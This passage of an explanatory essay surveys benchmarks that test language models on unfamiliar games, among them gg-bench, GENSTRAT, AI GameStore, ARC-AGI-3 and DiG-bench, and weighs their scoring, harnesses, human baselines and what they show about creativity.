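Lunt's explanation is that GPT-5 had not memorised enough chess for it to matter. In one match it spent hours trying and failing to force checkmate with a queen and a knight, then won by promoting a pawn to a second queen. The new games may also have been similar enough to the old ones for the same knowledge to help with both.

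Each pairing played only one match, so a single blunder could change a result by a whole point. The human players, who included Lunt's grandmother, were beginners, and most had never played chess. The models received a list of legal moves each turn, which removed one source of mistakes. GPT-5 ran at a medium reasoning setting. Lunt calls the experiment a pilot and says it proves nothing definite.

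He also thinks it was unfair to the humans, because they had no chance to practise. They did learn during matches. One player kept accidentally killing her own pieces in Shove, then worked out a strategy and came back to win. Lunt would have preferred everyone to play each game a hundred times and to measure how much they improved, but he thought the result was obvious in advance because the models could not learn from one match to the next. Epoch AI's later test, which let models keep notes between attempts, was closer to what he wanted.

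### gg-bench

Lunt's games will be of little use once models have trained on them, and inventing more takes work. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent new games instead. Their benchmark, gg-bench, consists of a procedure for generating games and 126 games they made with it.

They first asked OpenAI's o1 for 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games that people could play in a text window. For each rulebook, o1 also wrote a program to run the game and a description of the possible moves. This cost $1,162.

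To create opponents that could play each game, they trained a small agent per game by self-play for a million steps, rewarding it with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They saved a copy every 250,000 steps and had the agent play against its earlier copies. During a match, the agent simulated 100 continuations from the current position before each move.

Most of the games failed the filters. Some programs crashed, some games never ended because the program did not detect a win, and some had so many possible moves that training an agent was impractical. To check that a good player could win, Verma and colleagues had the saved copies of each agent play each other, and discarded the game unless one copy beat another more than 80% of the time. If a game passed, they used the losing copy as the opponent for the language models. The winning copies beat these opponents 91% of the time on average, so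 a strong player can score well.

In Isolation, one of the surviving games, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Nobody may claim a square next to one already taken, and the first player without a move loses. In Prime Claim, players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the player's score, but any other number also gives the opponent points based on its factors. More than a third of the games are number games like Prime Claim, probably because they are the easiest to program correctly.

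Each model played 30 matches of every game. It received the rules, the current position and a list of valid moves. Models that answer directly did badly, with GPT-4o winning 8.9% of its matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.5%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better, with OpenAI's o3-mini winning 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 32.5% and o1 36.3%. In one match that Verma and colleagues examined, o1 made a poor exchange of pieces, left its home row undefended and left one piece unmoved throughout.

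The jump from 9% to over 30% is hard to explain by memory, because nobody had played these games before, but better calculation would explain it. Isolation has at most 8,192 arrangements of claimed squares, so a computer can work out perfect play instantly, and a model can play well without any insight by carefully checking its options. The study also has no human baseline. The researchers played ten of the games, but only to check that the programs matched the rules. The model with the best score, o1, also wrote the games, which may have given it an advantage.

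Verma and colleagues expect better models to be able to write harder games, so the benchmark can become more difficult as the systems it tests improve. When they repeated the process using the weaker GPT-4o to write the games, only 10 of its 1,000 games passed the filters, and eight of those were near copies of noughts and crosses.

### Card games from a generator

The gg-bench scores date from early 2025. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on new games written by a conventional program instead of a language model. The program assembles two-player betting games from parts such as hidden cards, auctions, swaps and rounds of betting. In one of these games, a player can peek at one of the opponent's cards at a 50% risk of paying a chip, and a player holding a king may get the chance to swap a card. When the hands are compared, players lose three points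 for every king they hold.

The researchers sampled 12,351 games, kept 2,000 that were playable and fair, and picked 50 of those that differed as much as possible from one another. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. Each match was a single deal, and the models played every deal twice with the seats swapped so that neither benefited from better cards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, but its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. The gap between the best and worst models was wider in the hardest games.

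The researchers could calculate an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average, for 27 of the games. Five leading models broke even against this strategy, while the three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose a move as good as any alternative in 99.1% of its decisions. The strongest models still fell short of perfect play because they almost always made the same move in the same situation, whereas a perfect player sometimes has to vary its moves at random so that the opponent cannot predict them. The researchers estimate that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this predictability.

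The best models of September 2026 could read the rules of a new card game and immediately play it almost perfectly. This is strong evidence of generality within a family of games but weaker evidence of creativity, because a game small enough for one computer to solve may also be small enough for a model to handle by careful calculation. The hardest games were too large to solve, so the researchers could only rank the models against each other on those games, and no people took part.

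Shadarevian and colleagues set out to measure general strategic knowledge and do not claim to test for originality. They say that new games rule out memorised solutions but let models carry over such knowledge. A model that is good at one of these games is apparently good at the others too. Ratings predicted from the 50 games agreed almost perfectly with results on ten more generated games, and the models ranked similarly on six games of other kinds, including a board game and a negotiation.

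### Games that people make for each other

A generator can produce any number of games, but most of them may be unlike the games people would choose to play. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that a test of human-like intelligence should draw on the "Multiverse of Human Games", their term for all the games that people could design and other people could enjoy. They see games as small versions of real activities, in which people practise planning, navigating and guessing what others intend. On this view, a system that could learn any such game as quickly as a person does would have most of the abilities that people need in life.

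Nobody can test a system on every possible game, so Ying and colleagues built a platform, AI GameStore, that samples from popular ones. They started with thousands of titles from the charts of Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam, kept those with many reviews and high ratings, and had a language model judge which would work as short browser games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote a simplified version of each. One of the researchers played it and described what was wrong, and the model fixed it. Each game went through about five rounds of fixes on average and took around half an hour to produce.

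They made 100 games this way and recruited 106 people online to play ten games each, for two minutes per game. Seven models played the same games through a harness that paused the game every second, showed the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and prompted the model for the next second's key presses. The models therefore had as much playing time as the people but much more time to think, and many took at least 20 minutes to play a two-minute game.

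The researchers set the median human score at 100 for each game and combined the results with a geometric mean, counting any score below 1 as 1. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored about 8. Very low scores pull a geometric mean down sharply, so this does not mean that it played every game 8% as well as a person. A model that equalled the median person at half the games and failed completely at the other half would score only 10, the square root of 100 × 1. The models' actual results were also uneven. They achieved almost nothing on 30–40% of the games, reached 10–30% of the human score on most of the rest, and beat the median person at a handful of easy ones.

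The models did worst at games that require memory, planning or working out hidden rules. A model could not respond to anything that happened within the second, but slow reactions can't be the main cause of the poor results, because the models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games, where timing hardly matters.

The human baseline is the best feature of this test, although the players may not have been new to this kind of game. Other participants rated the mechanics of the adapted games as very similar to those of the originals (85.6 out of 100), and some of the players had probably come across the originals or similar games. The models may have read about those games too, but reading about a platform game does little to prepare a player to time a jump.

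### Are models still bad at unfamiliar video games?

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks results like these reflect a basic limitation. In a 2026 paper, quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, he and his colleagues write that a language model playing a game it has not seen before will meet "almost certain failure". He said of language models, "They absolutely suck. All of them," in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, an interview about a game benchmark he had adapted for them.

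*Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, an account of the paper by NYU's Tandon engineering school, explains why three types of AI system struggle with new games. Programs that learn by trial and error become experts at one game, but can fail if the colours or positions on the screen shift. Planning programs are more flexible but need a fast and accurate simulation, which most video games don't provide. Language models learn mainly from text and have little experience of acting in a game and seeing what happens. When they succeed at a well-known game, it is often because engineers have built software for that game to read the screen, keep notes and carry out moves.

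Togelius and his colleagues propose a much harder test. A system would have to play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, without having trained on them, in about the time a person needs. They say that researchers are "nowhere near" solving this and are not seriously trying. Popular Science reports that one program that learned through curiosity needed about 37 hours of continuous play to finish a game, while people usually work out even unfamiliar mechanics in under ten hours. Togelius argues that passing the test would probably require real creativity as well as planning and abstract thought.

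Results from the second half of 2026 contradict the claim that failure is almost certain, at least for games with written rules. GPT-6 Astra's card playing is one example. Another comes from *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of 70 games whose rules the player normally has to discover. A Gemini model beat 18 of them when it had to discover the rules and 69 when the testers told it the rules. The games were new to the model in both cases, so novelty alone doesn't explain its losses.

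The evidence on video games is more mixed. *Game2Player* (2026), published in November, reports that the strongest commercial models get about 60% of the way through the tasks in PlayerBench, a collection of downloadable games. Making progress on a task is easier than finishing it, though, and the paper's own small model averaged 31.2% progress but completed only 15% of the tasks. Since anyone can download the games, they may also have been in the commercial models' training data, which is not allowed under Togelius's test. In August, Google DeepMind (2026), which develops agents that play 3D video games, was still describing what a general gaming agent "could" do for game studios.

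Togelius's stricter challenge therefore still stands, but failing it would not show that a system lacks ideas. A video game player must also recognise objects on a screen, time its actions and know how things fall or break. Togelius says that designers tailor games to human abilities and common sense. A model might understand what to do and still fail because it mistimes a jump.

Some of the weakness also seems to come from lack of practice. *Game2Player* trained two small models on a large collection of games and then tested them on GameWorld, a benchmark that shares no games or tasks with the collection. Both models scored more than 20 points higher than their versions without this training.

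## Games whose rules the player must discover

Players who know the rules of a game only have to find a good strategy. If the testers keep the rules and the goal secret, players also have to discover those by trying things and watching what happens. One such game shows rows of coloured tiles and a single yellow cell at the bottom of the screen. A player soon learns which keys slide the tiles sideways, but still has to work out the goal. Some tiles also contain yellow cells, so the player may guess that these have to form a line and slide the tiles to make one. If the next level appears, the guess was right; otherwise, the player has to try another.

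An idea in these games counts as new if it is new to the player, since the designer already knew the rule. The games therefore test what Boden calls P-creativity. An idea has value if it helps the player predict what the game will do and finish the levels. A model's training data can't contain the rules of an unpublished game, but the model may still guess them using concepts it already has, such as gravity or symmetry.

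### Building a model of an unknown game

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, proposed a general way to run such tests. The group included several cognitive scientists and the AI researcher François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests described below. They start from the idea of a world model, an agent's internal picture of the objects, rules and causes in its surroundings, which it can use to predict what its actions would do. They call building and revising this picture through experience "world model induction", and they complain that most tests don't measure it. Researchers usually test how well a program plays after millions of practice steps, or change only the look or starting position of a game it already knows.

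Their alternative is games with structured novelty, in which the rules, mechanics, object properties or goals are unknown at the start, stay hidden or change during play. A new level of a familiar game doesn't qualify. Lunt's Hugs and Kisses would hardly qualify either, because every player read the rules first.

Ying and colleagues describe learning such a game as Bayesian inference at several levels. At the bottom is a model of this particular game, Ω<sub>1</sub>. Above it are more general models, Ω<sub>2</sub>, Ω<sub>3</sub> and so on, which contain knowledge such as how objects usually fall. After the player has made some observations, *e*, the probability of the whole set of models is proportional to a product:

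P(Ω | *e*) ∝ P(*e* | Ω<sub>1</sub>) × P(Ω<sub>1</sub> | Ω<sub>2</sub>) × …

The first factor measures how well the model of the game predicts what the player has seen. The second measures how plausible such a game is, given the player's general knowledge.

Suppose a player presses a key and a red block next to them disappears. The key might destroy red blocks, or it might destroy whatever is nearest, and the player finds these explanations equally likely. Trying the key beside another red block would teach the player nothing, because both explanations predict the same result. Trying it beside a blue block would help, because the predictions differ. If the blue block has a 90% chance of disappearing under the "nearest" explanation and a 10% chance under the "red" one, and it does disappear, the odds become nine to one in favour of "nearest". Ying and colleagues call choosing actions like the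 second one "planning to learn", and they want tests that reveal whether a system does it.

The formula also shows that a player with rich general models needs few observations, and the researchers regard this as the reason people learn so quickly. A system that has already learned thousands of games brings the same advantage to a new one, so it has less to discover.

They also say that ordinary people should be able to learn the games, so that testers can compare people with machines. The games should vary widely, and some should include other characters whose intentions the player has to guess. Since a game is only new once, designers need a process that keeps producing more. Besides counting wins, testers should look at how many attempts a system needs, where it explores, and how it answers questions about how the game works. If the system writes its theory of the game as a program, testers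 can read the program.

AutumnBench, from the Basis Research Institute, tests a system's model of how a world works. The system first explores a small grid world with no goal or reward. It then has to fill in hidden parts of a picture of that world, spot pictures in which something has gone wrong, and plan actions. In one world, adding a grey block makes a balloon sink, so a system that has understood this should notice a picture that breaks the rule. Testing the model has an advantage over counting wins, because a player can win by accident without knowing why.

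### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The best-known games with hidden rules belong to ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded this nonprofit in 2024 to run the ARC tests. Earlier versions of the tests were puzzles with no interaction. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, called environments, which the foundation's own small game studio made. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell, though a game may use only some of them. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

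Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial without words, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected games that had only one mechanic and just got bigger.

The foundation wanted a player's prior knowledge to matter as little as possible. It therefore allowed only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people develop very early:

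- objects hold together, persist, and can collide or hide each other
- shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, connected, or inside one another
- things fall, bounce and keep moving
- some objects act with a purpose.

The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures of things like flowers and keys, and green doesn't mean "go".

The designers also tried to make every game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. They considered two games in the set too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. This test doesn't measure how much a game shares with the thousands that a language model has read about.

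The 135 games fall into three sets, and people often mix up scores from different sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers. It requires the companies not to keep the data, but admits that some leakage is possible over time. It uses the other 55 games, which are fully private, for its annual competition.

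According to the technical report, the hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately unlike them. The foundation's current testing policy contradicts this by describing the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. A score on one set is therefore a poor predictor of a score on another.

To check that people could solve the games, the foundation paid 486 members of the public $115 to $140 each, plus $5 per game solved, to play in San Francisco. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered keeping a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all.

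### Scoring by the number of actions

A program can get through many of these games without understanding them. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one that needed no training and no language model. It kept a map of the screens it had seen and the actions it had tried, and used the map to explore systematically. On an early preview of ARC-AGI-3, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on the leading language models of 2025.

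The foundation wanted to discourage this kind of search, so it scores players by how few actions they need. If a person finishes a level in *h* actions and an AI system needs *a*, the system's score for the level is:

level score = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

If the person takes 10 actions and the system takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the score is 0.01, or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so the system's thinking time doesn't affect its score.

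The scoring has changed slightly since the launch. At first, the baseline *h* came from the second-best of the ten people, and a level score could not exceed 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By the April version of the technical report, the baseline was close to the median of the people who finished the level, such as third place out of five. The foundation had also raised the cap to 1.15, so that a system that beats the baseline on one level can make up for a small loss on another.

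Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2 and ten times as many on level 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.01) / 15, or about 10%. Even with perfect efficiency on those three levels, it could score only 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all the games.

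To save money, the foundation ends an official run once the model has used five times the median human number of actions on a level. The model in the earlier example, which took 100 actions against the human's 10, would therefore have run out of moves and scored nothing. Even with the squaring, a model that finished every level just within the limit would score about 4%, so a score below 1% means that the model failed to finish most levels.

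Critics have several objections to this scheme. One is that a score of 100% sounds like ordinary human performance but is well above it. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The foundation describes its baseline as strong but representative, and the April change brought it nearer to the middle of the group, but that group still excludes everyone who failed the level. The objection mattered little when models scored below 1%. It matters more now because a model that scores 60% is probably already ahead of most people.

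Another complaint is that squaring the ratio makes a moderately slow player look incompetent. The foundation replies that a plain ratio would give 50% to a system that needs twice as many actions as a person, which would make it harder to tell nearly human play from much clumsier play. It based the formula on a standard robotics measure that rewards a robot for reaching its destination by a short path.

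For a test of creativity, the most important objection is that the scoring penalises experiments. A player who tries something just to see what it does loses points unless it turns out to help. Models aren't told how the foundation will score them, so a model may explore thoroughly without knowing that this lowers its score. The foundation argues that every action in the real world also takes time and carries some risk. That is a fair reason to call efficient play intelligent. But taking a hundred moves doesn't make a discovery less original, and the number of levels completed is a better measure of whether the player found the rules at all.

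### Mistaking new games for Tetris

The early failures are informative because ARC Prize keeps the models' written reasoning as well as their moves. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it examined 160 replays and reasoning records from public games. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked their findings.

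The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but never worked out how it helped to complete the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture. Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never worked out how to use the two keys together to reproduce the picture, and it scored zero.

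The models also mistook new games for old ones. They interpreted unfamiliar mechanics as those of Tetris, Frogger, Pong, Sokoban or Boulder Dash, and then wasted moves testing the rules of those games. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about matching keys, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning, which suggested that an object in the middle of the screen might be the ball. A person who knew Breakout would rarely make this mistake. People also compare new games with familiar ones, which is a sensible way to begin, but the models identified games from only a slight visual resemblance.

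The last problem was that a model could finish a level and still draw the wrong conclusion about the rules. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions using the false theory that a click teleported its character. It kept this theory on the second level, where the player has to push shapes into matching places, and never recovered. A test that counted finishing the first level as discovering the rules would have been wrong.

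The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a theory and stick to it, often wrongly. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but didn't commit to any. In the game ar25, it described the central mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5 was fairly good at the part of creativity that involves having ideas, but bad at recognising which of its ideas was valuable.

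### How much a model may remember

Some of this confusion may have come from the harness. At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short instruction and no tools. It argued that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need engineers' help with a new task, and that a harness full of clever strategies would measure the intelligence of the people who built it.

The foundation's main evidence came from a harness built at Duke University, which let a model write code to search through its record of the game. Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it in a variant of the game TR87, but 0% either way in another game, BP35. The foundation concluded that success with a special harness doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, and The Decoder accordingly described TR87 as known and BP35 as unfamiliar.

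That reading is doubtful. According to the technical report, the researchers built their harnesses around three games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, which don't include TR87, and could not see the rest of the public set. The harness seems to have helped a great deal with one game its makers hadn't prepared for and not at all with another. This is still a reason not to treat a high score with a harness as a sign of general ability, but it also suggests that Opus 4.6 was capable of solving some of the games it was failing.

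In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games to the way the official harness handled memory. The model had just solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, yet it scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

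OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder, the foundation replied that it uses a standard approach, without any company's special settings, so that comparisons are fair. The dispute was partly about whether it had tested OpenAI's models through an outdated interface. The foundation has since begun to report two scores, one from a standard harness that lets a model carry forward notes it selects and one from a "provider adapter" harness that uses the memory features of the model's developer.

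OpenAI's argument is the stronger one when the aim is to test creativity. A person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago, and a model that can't is at a disadvantage unrelated to its ideas. Letting the model keep its reasoning gives it no information about the game. If a harness contains advice on how to play, however, some of the insight belongs to the engineer. The standard score is still useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions.

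The dispute also weakens the analysis of the 160 runs, because a player that loses its reasoning after each move would probably keep returning to questions it had already settled, as GPT-5.5 did.

### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.37% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% two weeks later. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter, according to ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By 17 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%.

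The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the perfect score required the provider adapter and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on that harness with 81.2%.

The table keeps the three sets of games apart.

| 2026 | System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Semi-private | Standard | 0.37% |
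| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| July | Tycho | Public | Custom | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
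| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 100% |
| December | Tufa Labs | Fully private | Custom, offline | 72.56% |

Scores on the public games are the weakest evidence, because the agents' makers could study those games beforehand. In July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* already listed three agents, including Tycho, with scores between 99% and 100% on these games. Two of the three write their theory of the game as a program and use it to plan. ARC Prize itself has released a program that scores 100% on the public games just by replaying people's moves.

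The competition is harder to prepare for in this way because only a small trusted group sees the fully private games. ARC Prize requires entries to be open source and cuts off internet access during testing, so entrants can't use models like GPT-6.2 Astra. The research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and nobody claimed the $700,000 prize for a perfect score. But the entrants built their systems specifically for this kind of game, so the result is weaker evidence of generality than a similar score from a commercial model would be.

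GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games are the most impressive. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, which brute force could not achieve. With the standard harness, its score rose as it thought longer before each move, from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. The cost of the run fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model finished in fewer moves. With the provider adapter, its score was above 98% at every effort level from medium to maximum.

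According to the foundation, GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a short list of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. The spring models had failed to work out rules from their observations. The shorthand is arguably a small but useful invention, though programmers have been writing compact notations for games for decades.

By the autumn, a model could play an unfamiliar game without instructions and work out both the rules and the goal more efficiently than most people. This is strong evidence of a modest kind of P-creativity. The designers kept the rules simple because most people should need only a few minutes to find them, and built them from concepts that nearly everyone already has. The foundation seems to agree that the test is missing something. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to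 test what it calls the "invention gap", with tasks that require both new ideas and known ones.

### DiG-bench

A separate group led by Ruairidh Battleday had already tried to make the discoveries themselves harder. *DiG-bench*, short for "Discovery in Games", contains 70 text-only games. The player usually sees a single line of characters and has fewer than ten possible actions. The group chose text because language models handle it best, so a failure is unlikely to come from misreading a picture. They wrote the games by hand and keep 49 of them private.

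They define discovery as finding and making sense of previously unexplained regularities, so that the player can summarise what it has seen and reason about new situations. Ying and colleagues would call this building a world model. Some of the regularities are odd. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, based on the puzzles about knights who tell the truth and knaves who lie, the knaves start telling the truth when the knights outnumber them.

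Many of the games have a "creative mode", in which players can experiment without using up the level's limited steps. In one of the public games, the player has learned that using an object written as "n" builds a bridge over a barrier, but the third level's barrier is three characters wide, too wide for the bridge. In creative mode, the player finds that a bridge built while standing on a "~" is three times as long. Back in the real level, it is too late to win, so the player waits for the level to restart, carries the "~" to the barrier and crosses. A scoring system like that of ARC-AGI-3 would penalize this experimenting, but DiG-bench only checks whether the player finishes the levels.

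Of the models tested on all 70 games, the strongest, Claude Opus 5, won 50, and the weakest, a small open model called Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. The researchers sorted the games into seven tiers by how hard they were for machines, and Opus 5 won about 40% of the games in the two hardest tiers. Each model played most games only once, so small differences between models mean little.

Discovering the rules is the main difficulty, as the earlier comparison of Gemini's results with and without them showed. When it had the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly used creative mode. It still lost one game, but it finished seven of that game's eight levels, compared with two when it had to find the rules itself.

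At least one person beat each game at the first attempt. This shows that the games are fair, but it doesn't give an average human score. The researchers found players through academic contacts and puzzle-solving communities, so the players tended to enjoy puzzles. Some played for more than an hour without a break, and one kept thinking about a game over dinner. On the levels that both people and Gemini finished, people averaged 49 steps and Gemini averaged 46.

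The researchers also rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored below 1% on the semi-private set, cleared every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level and people averaged 47, though the medians were almost identical. This suggests that in ARC-AGI-3 the model had struggled more with seeing the grid than with working out the rules. The foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on TR87 from the same kind of grid once it had the Duke harness. But that harness let Opus process the grid with code, which may have made the grid easier to read.

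The results from the text versions are inconclusive. Some of the original puzzles are spatial, so turning them into a line of characters changes them. The DiG-bench harness also kept the model's reasoning between moves, so memory could account for part of the improvement.

Harnesses made much less difference to DiG-bench scores. On the two hardest tiers, Opus 5 did no better with Prime Agent, a harness that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, than with the basic harness. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing from agent software either. But the basic harness already preserved each model's reasoning where the provider allowed it, so it largely avoided the fault that OpenAI had found in ARC-AGI-3.

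A later harness seems to have helped. *Schema* (September 2026) describes a system in which the model infers a program to represent the unknown game. On the 21 public DiG-bench games, GPT-6 Astra won more games with Schema, lost fewer lives and used less text for each level it finished. Those games had been public for only a few weeks, but an engineer could have looked at them while designing the harness, so the private games would be a better test.

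Battleday and colleagues found that agents could not beat many of the games, but that the latest models could discover unknown rules in many kinds of new game. They suspect the models can do this because companies now train them in so many different simulated environments that many short games lie between examples the models have already practised on. If they are right, a game can be absent from the internet, with rules that nobody has written down, and still not be very new to the model.

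## Why new games stay close to known ones

An unpublished game can still be predictable to someone who knows other games. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) used 20 private, unpublished games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. Lehmann notes that they rely on ideas familiar to language models, such as finding a path, matching objects and checking whether a number is odd or even. Lehmann gave models each game's source code with about half of the levels removed, and asked for a Python program that could play the missing ones. Programs by the four strongest models solved 97–100% of the test episodes. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, which the models may have read about, programs solved only 43–75%, because those games are harder.

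Two tasks are close together in concept space if the same concepts can be used to solve both. (This is different from Boden's conceptual space.) Concept-space proximity is the degree to which a system can solve a new task with concepts it already has from other tasks. Winning a game that is close to known ones shows that a system can pick out which of its concepts apply, but not that it can form a concept it lacked.

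The blog post *Let's teach an LLM to play a game* (2026) makes the same complaint about language model research in general. Its author skimmed many papers and found that most "held out" examples looked similar enough to the training data that interpolation, or filling in between known cases, could explain the results.

### Board game night and *Baba Is You*

Readers of *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a 2026 online post about an interview, argued over how much a new game differs from known ones. Howard, an AI researcher who worked on some of the first large language models, had said that models are good at combining what they remember but cannot go outside their training data. One commenter gave the example of someone at a board game night learning a game they have never played. The game is technically out of distribution, but the player already knows about dice, boards and pieces, and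 mostly has to apply that knowledge to a slightly new combination.

Another commenter replied that this was a problem within the distribution. They expected Claude 4.6 to cope with a simple mixture of chess, checkers, shogi, Go and the ancient game of Ur, and proposed *Baba Is You* as a better example of a distant game.

In this puzzle game, released in 2019, the rules are spelled out on the board in word blocks that the player can push around. As long as three blocks in a row read "wall is stop", nobody can walk through walls. If the player pushes one of those blocks out of line, the walls no longer block the way. Other sentences determine which object the player controls and what counts as winning, and the player can rewrite those too. Experience with other games still helps, as the commenter says, but some of it applies only indirectly and causes trouble if the player applies it directly.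 Players have learned from nearly every earlier game that a wall is a fixed obstacle, and here they have to give up that assumption. This resembles what Boden calls transforming a space, except that the designer has already decided which rules can change.

*Baba Is You* is also less distant than it used to be, since a game's distance depends on who is playing and when. Solutions to its main levels are online, so a current model was probably trained on text that explains the trick of moving the rules. Players have made many more levels, mostly without published solutions, but a model playing one of these already has the central concept.

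A third commenter doubted that the notion explained anything. If "inside the training distribution" covers everything people have written and everything one can make by recombining it, it is hard to say what lies outside. Saying after a failure that the model strayed too far explains the failure only if one could have predicted it. Another commenter noted that "outside" could mean slightly beyond the training data or all the rest of human thought. To answer these objections, a tester would have to estimate a game's distance from the training data before anyone plays it.

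### Why random games are unplayable

Lunt would have preferred games with nothing in common with existing ones. In an appendix to *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3*, he says he first tried to find a way to generate them at random.

He started from a very general definition of a game, which doesn't require a grid, pieces or cards. A game has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states, each written as a string of *n* bits, and connections that determine which states a player can move to from each state. The players take turns until one of them reaches a winning state.

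A game drawn at random from this space would almost certainly be gibberish, because every state would have its own rules. Lunt compares it to a version of chess in which the pieces move differently in every position, so nothing a player learned in one position would help in the next.

Sensible games are very rare among all possible games. If *n* is 10, there are 1,024 states and 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 possible connections between them. Each connection may be present or absent, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> games, even before choosing the winning states. A rulebook of 10,000 characters takes up 80,000 bits, so there are at most 2<sup>80,000</sup> rulebooks of that length. Nearly all the games therefore have no rulebook that short, and can be explained only by listing their moves more or less one by one.

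A computer could still play such a small game perfectly by working backwards from the winning states. This would require no ideas, so the game is useless as a test of creativity.

People prefer games with a few rules and a great deal of strategy. Lunt points out that nobody invented chess in one go. Players had to try thousands of games before they knew what the rules led to and could improve them. He thinks designers reuse grids, pieces and decks of cards for the same reason. Playable games are so rare among all possible games that it makes sense to start near one that already works. Lunt did this with his own three new games.

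### What uncomputability rules out

Lunt also considered generating short rulebooks at random and keeping those that lead to deep strategy. He concluded that this was impossible because no program could measure how deep a game's strategy was.

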